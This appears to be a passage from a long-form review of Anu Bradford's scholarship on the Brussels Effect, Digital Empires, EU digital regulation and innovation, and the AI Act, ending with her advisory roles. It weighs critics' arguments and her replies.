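Governments' motives are easier to trace, and some of the results fit her theory poorly. *The limits of passive power* (2025), an article in the *European Law Journal* about Singapore's competition law, compares the Brussels Effect with a rival explanation, that EU norms spread when the EU attaches conditions to its agreements or when governments learn from several models and mix them.

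Singapore passed a competition law only when the United States made one a condition of a trade agreement, although its small, trade-dependent economy should have made it a good case for Bradford's argument. Hong Kong was more exposed to EU enforcement but still resisted such a law for nearly fifteen years, until Beijing signalled its support. In both places, companies neither adopted EU standards themselves nor lobbied for EU-style rules.

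Bradford can reply that she never claimed the Brussels Effect was the only way for EU rules to spread. In 2014 she wrote that market forces and political pressure can work side by side or in sequence. This is reasonable, but if trade agreements, technical help and imitation all count as channels of the de jure effect, almost any foreign law that resembles an EU law will seem to support the theory. The original version, in which exporters adjust first and then lobby their governments, is easier to test. Neither step happened in Singapore or Hong Kong, so these cases are also evidence against the de facto effect, at least for competition law.

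### Is the effect overstated?

The EU also failed to set the global standard for sustainability reporting. Many observers had expected it to do so when it adopted a demanding reporting law for companies in 2022. *Beyond the Brussels Effect*, by Stavros Gadinis and Silvia Fregoni, describes the surprising rise of the International Sustainability Standards Board instead. Gadinis had written an article with Bradford in 2018. Bradford's five conditions may help explain the result, because a company can write separate reports for Europe and the rest of the world more easily than it can run two chemical plants.

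For *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (2026), Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, used a survey of companies that the centre ran with wvib, an industrial association from the Black Forest. They concluded that the effect exists and shows up in companies' product specifications and processes, but is not a reliable competitive advantage. They also found that official strategy papers praised the effect and hardly mentioned its costs.

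As an association of companies, wvib has an interest in lighter regulation. Its chief executive used the results to call for rules that smaller companies can manage, according to the Centre for European Policy. The survey is also less relevant to the theory itself than to Bradford's secondary claim that European companies benefit when EU rules spread, because their competitors then face the same costs. The survey suggests that European companies cannot count on this benefit.

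Others object that Bradford describes influence as running only outward from Brussels, when foreign companies and governments also try to shape EU rules before they take effect. Bradford acknowledges the lobbying but thinks it rarely succeeds, because the EU keeps passing strict rules over companies' objections and because consumer and environmental groups have more influence in Brussels than in Washington. Patrin considers this too lenient. She writes that activists cannot match the resources of large companies and that trade associations have helped to weaken the EU's plans on carbon dioxide emissions.

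Patrin also asks whether the effect could undermine itself. The further an EU rule reaches, the more a company gains by weakening it, so the effect's success should attract more lobbying. Bradford made the first half of this argument in 2014, when she wrote that lobbying in Brussels yields more than lobbying a regulator with less global influence. Ylönen (2026), in *Reconceptualising the Brussels Effect*, takes this further and proposes revising the concept to include corporate lobbying and pressure from other countries. That seems right, because strict standards are one of Bradford's five conditions for the effect, and outsiders can work to change them.

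Two reviewers raise concerns about democracy. *Brussels Effect*, a 2020 review in the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, criticizes EU rulemaking as opaque and says policymakers often do not count the costs in advance. Bradford answers that the EU does assess the impact of its rules, though it started later than the United States and the practice is less entrenched. She concedes in the book that Americans cannot hold European politicians responsible for decisions that affect them. Patrin thinks she is still too comfortable with rule by experts. Bradford considers the technical character of EU rulemaking a strength because it keeps many rules out of reach of populist politics, while Patrin fears that it will further weaken the EU's legitimacy at home and spread the same problem abroad.

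### Is it fading?

Bradford has always expected the EU's share of the world economy to shrink. In the 2021 interview, she gave several reasons why its regulatory power should outlast its economic weight. Regulatory institutions take a long time to build. Demand for strict consumer protection depends more on income per person than on the size of an economy, and China's income per person was still too low. China also relies on exports, while importing markets set standards. Where China was developing its own regulation, she said, it was often copying the EU.

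Bradford also listed developments that could prove her wrong. Populist governments might take powers back from Brussels. 3D printing could make it cheap to produce different versions of a product, and geo-blocking, which limits an online service by the user's location, does the same for software. Both technologies would weaken non-divisibility, which the worldwide part of the theory depends on.

Technology companies increasingly withhold new services from European users and blame EU law, according to the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025). The article lists Europe's relatively open markets and its position as the world's largest importer of digital services among the main drivers of the Brussels effect. According to its title, the EU itself would be to blame for any decline.

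Companies that complain about a law have a reason to exaggerate its consequences, and some of these services may only be delayed. But withholding one feature costs a company much less than leaving Europe, the option Bradford expected companies to reject. A company that withholds a feature keeps most of its European revenue, and the EU rule does not change the version it sells elsewhere.

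## Digital Empires, AI regulation and advice to the European Commission

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford focused on the EU, whose rules companies follow worldwide. That leaves out much of the internet, where American companies provide most of the services Europeans use and China has built a large industry of its own. In her second book, *Digital Empires: The Global Battle to Regulate Technology* (September 2023), she compares how the United States, China and the EU govern the digital economy and considers whose approach will spread.

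### Three models and two kinds of conflict

Bradford calls the American model market-driven. It leaves technology companies largely to regulate themselves, on the view that government interference slows innovation and threatens free speech. Her main example is Section 230 of a 1996 law, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Meta, Facebook's owner. Congress has also never passed a general privacy law. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford attributes this record to faith in free markets, deadlock in Congress and lobbying. Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta spent over $55 million lobbying Washington in 2021, up from $34 million in 2020.

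The European model is rights-driven: lawmakers intervene to protect users' rights, democracy and fair competition. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 limits what companies may do with personal data. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 restricts how the largest platforms can shut out rivals, and the Digital Services Act of the same year covers harmful and illegal content. These laws have had wide political support. The European Parliament passed the Digital Markets Act by 588 votes to 11.

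In China's state-driven model, the government steers technology companies toward its own goals, including political control. For years it still gave them about as much commercial freedom as American companies had. Then it began what Bradford, in *What is at Stake if Antitrust Regulation Fails?*, called "an unprecedented crackdown" on the industry.

Bradford describes two kinds of conflict, horizontal ones between governments and vertical ones between governments and companies. A single dispute can involve both. *Who's Rulin' Who?*, Cohen's (2024) review of the book, opens with a European privacy activist who went to court in Ireland because the Irish regulator would not stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The dispute was vertical because the regulator's duties conflicted with Facebook's business, and horizontal because European privacy law conflicted with American surveillance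 law.

Bradford considers the future of liberal democracy the most important question in these conflicts. She thinks liberal democracy could deteriorate if democracies lose to what she calls "techno-autocracies", or if democratic governments lose to their own technology companies.

Bradford expects the American model to lose ground, with the European model gaining among democracies and the Chinese model appealing to authoritarian governments. She could point to growing public anger at technology companies in the United States and to several bills in Congress, though none of the major ones had passed. Washington has since moved the other way. In his first week back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and a few weeks later Vice President Vance urged the EU to copy the American approach. These moves make it less likely that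 the United States will soon move toward the European model, but they are weak evidence of which model other countries will choose.

In a critical review of Bradford's work, Huq (2025), a law professor at Chicago, doubts that digital rules will converge much, arguing that the growing conflict between the United States and China will limit agreement to less important questions. Bradford can answer that the Brussels Effect does not need governments to agree, because companies spread the rules themselves. That answer works for privacy settings but not for technology that governments treat as a matter of national security, since a chipmaker cannot ignore an American export ban.

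The book won the 2024 Stein Rokkan Prize for comparative social science, which the International Science Council awards with the University of Bergen and a European association of political scientists. According to the Council's *Anu Bradford wins the 2024 Stein Rokkan Prize with her 'path-breaking' book*, the jury called it "path-breaking" and praised Bradford for using her legal background to chart regulation in all three places and its economic, social and political effects. The jury also commended her for analysing the rules in their cultural and social setting. The *Financial Times* named it one of the best books of 2023.

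### The case that EU rules hold back innovation

One objection to the comparison in *Digital Empires* is that regulation has held back Europe's technology companies. The United States regulates lightly and has Apple, Google and Microsoft, while Europe regulates heavily and has no company like them. European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73 percent for American companies. Vance told the Europeans in 2025 that they were "late to the race" in AI because of their regulations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

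Bradford had already answered this argument in "The False Choice", which the *Northwestern University Law Review* published in October 2024. She gives much of the evidence for the critics' case herself.

The legal scholar Anupam Chander argues that American start-ups could experiment because they faced little liability for users' posts and few privacy rules. Tal Zarsky, also a legal scholar, writes that if the whole world had strictly followed the EU's 1995 data protection law, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon".

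The economic part concerns small companies, because some costs of obeying a law do not shrink with the size of the business. If a privacy rule costs every company €500,000 in legal advice and new software, a company with €1 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with €1 million spends half. The rule could therefore protect the large companies it was meant to restrain.

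There is evidence that the GDPR has held back some innovation. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in 2022 that many apps left Google's app store after the GDPR took effect, and concluded that it had "substantial costs in foregone innovation". A survey of AI start-ups found that the GDPR could hurt young companies, which often have few customers and need data from others to train their systems. Bradford adds that weak enforcement makes the trade-off worse, because companies pay to comply while users may get little extra privacy.

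Bradford accepts that these costs exist, but notes that some of the lost apps may have been copies of others. She disputes that the costs explain why Europe lacks technology giants.

Bradford's best argument is that Europe produced no company comparable to Google, founded in 1998, or Facebook, founded in 2004, even though it regulated the internet lightly in those years. An EU directive from 2000 protected platforms in much the same way as Section 230, and the Commission did not open its first competition investigation of Google until 2010. The main exception to this light regulation was the 1995 data protection law, which Zarsky blames but Bradford considers milder than the GDPR.

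The timing argument is weaker for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, more than four years after the GDPR took effect, so critics can at least blame the GDPR for the lack of a European rival.

Bradford also points out that EU rules have mostly affected large American companies, which have kept innovating. This does not answer the worry about start-ups, which lack Google's legal resources. A better reply is that without the GDPR, Europe would probably have 27 national privacy laws, which a small company would find harder to follow than one EU law.

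Finally, she argues that regulation can redirect innovation as well as reduce it. She relies on the economist Michael Porter's "Porter hypothesis" that a strict rule can push companies to invent something better and earn back more than the rule cost them. Her example is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. The change cost Meta billions of dollars a year, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose. But Bradford describes the change as a business strategy as well as a response to EU law, so it is stronger evidence that privacy can be profitable than that regulation made it so.

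### Four other causes

Bradford then offers four other explanations for Europe's lag.

The first is that the EU does not have a true single market for digital services. A company expanding across Europe must deal with 24 official languages and 27 sets of national laws on matters such as consumer warranties. In a 2019 survey, more than 60 percent of European businesses called value-added tax procedures a significant obstacle to trading across the EU. In 2015, only 4 percent of the digital services consumed in the EU were sold across a border. Patrick Borre, who co-founded the ticketing company Billetto, said that a start-up in Denmark has a home market half the size of London and quickly reaches the limit of its growth there.

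The second cause is funding. European start-ups have traditionally relied on banks, which avoid risk, while American ones could turn to venture capital funds, which expect most of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses. Those funds get much of their money from pension funds and university endowments. American pension funds have been free to invest in them since the late 1970s, but European pension funds face tighter limits, and few European universities have large endowments. European venture funding, as a share of American funding, drops by about half in the late rounds, when companies need the most money. The American government also funded early work on the internet and on the technology behind Apple's Siri, while the EU has no defence research fund on that scale.

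This disadvantage may be shrinking. American venture firms' investments in Europe tripled between 2020 and 2021, to $83 billion.

Bradford's third cause is bankruptcy law. Founders often start with their own savings and personal loans, so a failed company can ruin them. American law generally frees them from their debts sooner and makes it easier to reorganise a struggling business. The legal scholar John Armour compared the United States with ten European jurisdictions and found that harsh personal bankruptcy laws discourage people from starting risky companies. Bradford notes that other research has found no relationship, citing a study of a bankruptcy reform in Finland. She adds that Europeans attach more shame to failure, which a change in the law would not quickly remove.

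The last cause is talent. A 2018 study found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 55 percent of America's billion-dollar start-ups. Another study found that 60 percent of top AI researchers worked at American institutions and 11 percent at European ones, and that over half of those in the United States were immigrants or foreign nationals. Some came from Europe, such as Ali Ghodsi, who left Sweden for Berkeley in 2009, planning to stay a year, and later co-founded the data company Databricks in San Francisco. Bradford blames European immigration rules, weaker links between universities and business, and tax laws that make stock options less attractive to employees. She has no directly comparable figures for immigrant founders in Europe, so she uses the share of founders from ethnic minorities, which she admits is an imperfect substitute.

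Bradford concludes that the EU should fix these problems and does not need to repeal the GDPR or abandon its AI law. She advises other governments to borrow digital rights from Europe and the rules on capital, bankruptcy and skilled immigration from the United States.

Bradford's four causes make it hard to believe that Europe would have its own Google if it had regulated less. But the United States and Europe differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much any one difference matters, whether it is regulation or one of her causes. She concedes that the causes' relative weight is hard to measure, but still calls the link between strict regulation and a weak technology industry "a perception, and not a reality". Her own evidence on the GDPR supports a more modest conclusion, that regulation has real costs for small companies but is probably not the main reason for the gap.

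### Bradford on AI and the AI Act

Bradford began defending the idea behind the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of artificial intelligence, before it became law. The title of her June 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", applied the usual talk of an AI race to regulation. In August 2025 she wrote about EU rules and American AI policy in the *New York Times*, under the headline "Trump Wants to Let A.I. Run Wild. This Might Stop Him". EU rules might do so through the Brussels Effect, because an American developer that wants European customers has to meet European rules whatever Washington decides.

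She gives her fullest reasoning in "The False Choice", where she says it is too early to know how AI regulation will affect innovation. But she expects common rules to spare companies a patchwork of national AI laws. People may also be quicker to use AI if they trust it. To help small companies, the Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", where they can test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

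Bradford also sees a risk that regulators may not understand a technology that changes so fast. A company might have to retrain its system for Europe on less data, which could leave Europeans with a worse product. Developers could avoid this by building one system to the EU standard and selling it everywhere, but she expects only some to do so. In terms of her earlier theory, she is unsure whether AI is non-divisible.

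Judging by the titles in her Columbia Law School CV, her talks in 2026 dealt increasingly with Europe's own position. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, she took part in a session on governing powerful AI and the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide for developers of large models. The same month she appeared in a session on Europe's fragmented single markets at the Munich Security Conference. In May she joined a Carnegie Endowment podcast whose title was a question about whether Europe risked becoming an American or Chinese "colony".

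The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as health care, education, employment and policing. Developers of general-purpose models, which other companies build on, must document them and summarise their training data. Developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model have further duties.

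Lawmakers planned for the Act to take effect in stages, with most of the rules for high-risk systems starting in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, in most cases until as late as December 2027, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The proposal kept the Act's basic structure but was a sign that the Commission had come to share some of the industry's worries about cost and readiness.

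American critics want more relief. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act mainly burdens American companies because they supply most of Europe's AI. Of the 12 developers that have probably passed the 10²⁵ threshold, seven are American and one is European. Fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. For Microsoft, which took in $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, that would be almost $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it was expecting from AI.

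That is the maximum for the most serious violations, not a forecast of what Microsoft will pay. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that EU rules explain Europe's lag. If American companies carry most of the burden, the Act should weaken them more than their European competitors. Both complaints can be true only if a smaller burden hurts European start-ups more, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

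Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). This looks like an early sign of the de facto Brussels Effect, but a company can mention a law in a report without changing its products. As with REACH, stronger evidence would come from a company that had opposed the rules before adopting them worldwide.

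Foreign laws are also ambiguous evidence of the de jure Brussels Effect. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does on high-risk ones. The similarity is consistent with EU influence, but a government could decide to regulate riskier uses more strictly without copying the EU.

### Adviser to Henna Virkkunen

Since June 2025, Bradford has been a special adviser to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, whose responsibilities include the AI Act and much of the EU's other digital law. Virkkunen belongs to Finland's National Coalition Party, whose parliamentary group Bradford advised in 2000.

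Special advisers are outside experts who advise a member of the Commission part-time and can keep their main jobs. They do not make the Commission's decisions. Some are paid, but it is unclear from Bradford's CV whether she is. The month before she started, she testified to the European Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States about the American response to EU digital regulation.

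Virkkunen's work includes simplifying the laws Bradford has defended. In 2024, before taking the post, Bradford wrote that complicated rules that differ between countries often hurt technology companies in Europe more than strict rules do. This supports replacing national rules with common ones and removing duplicate paperwork more than it supports weakening the protections themselves. She also advised the EU against abandoning digital regulation to catch up with the United States.

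Bradford is also involved with the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington group that campaigns for AI rules based on human rights and democracy. It gave her its AI Policy Leader Award for academia in 2024, and she joined its board in 2026. She writes about the AI Act while advising the commissioner responsible for it and helping to run a group that wants strong AI laws. Both roles fit views she already held, but they are relevant to how readers weigh her recent commentary on EU regulation.
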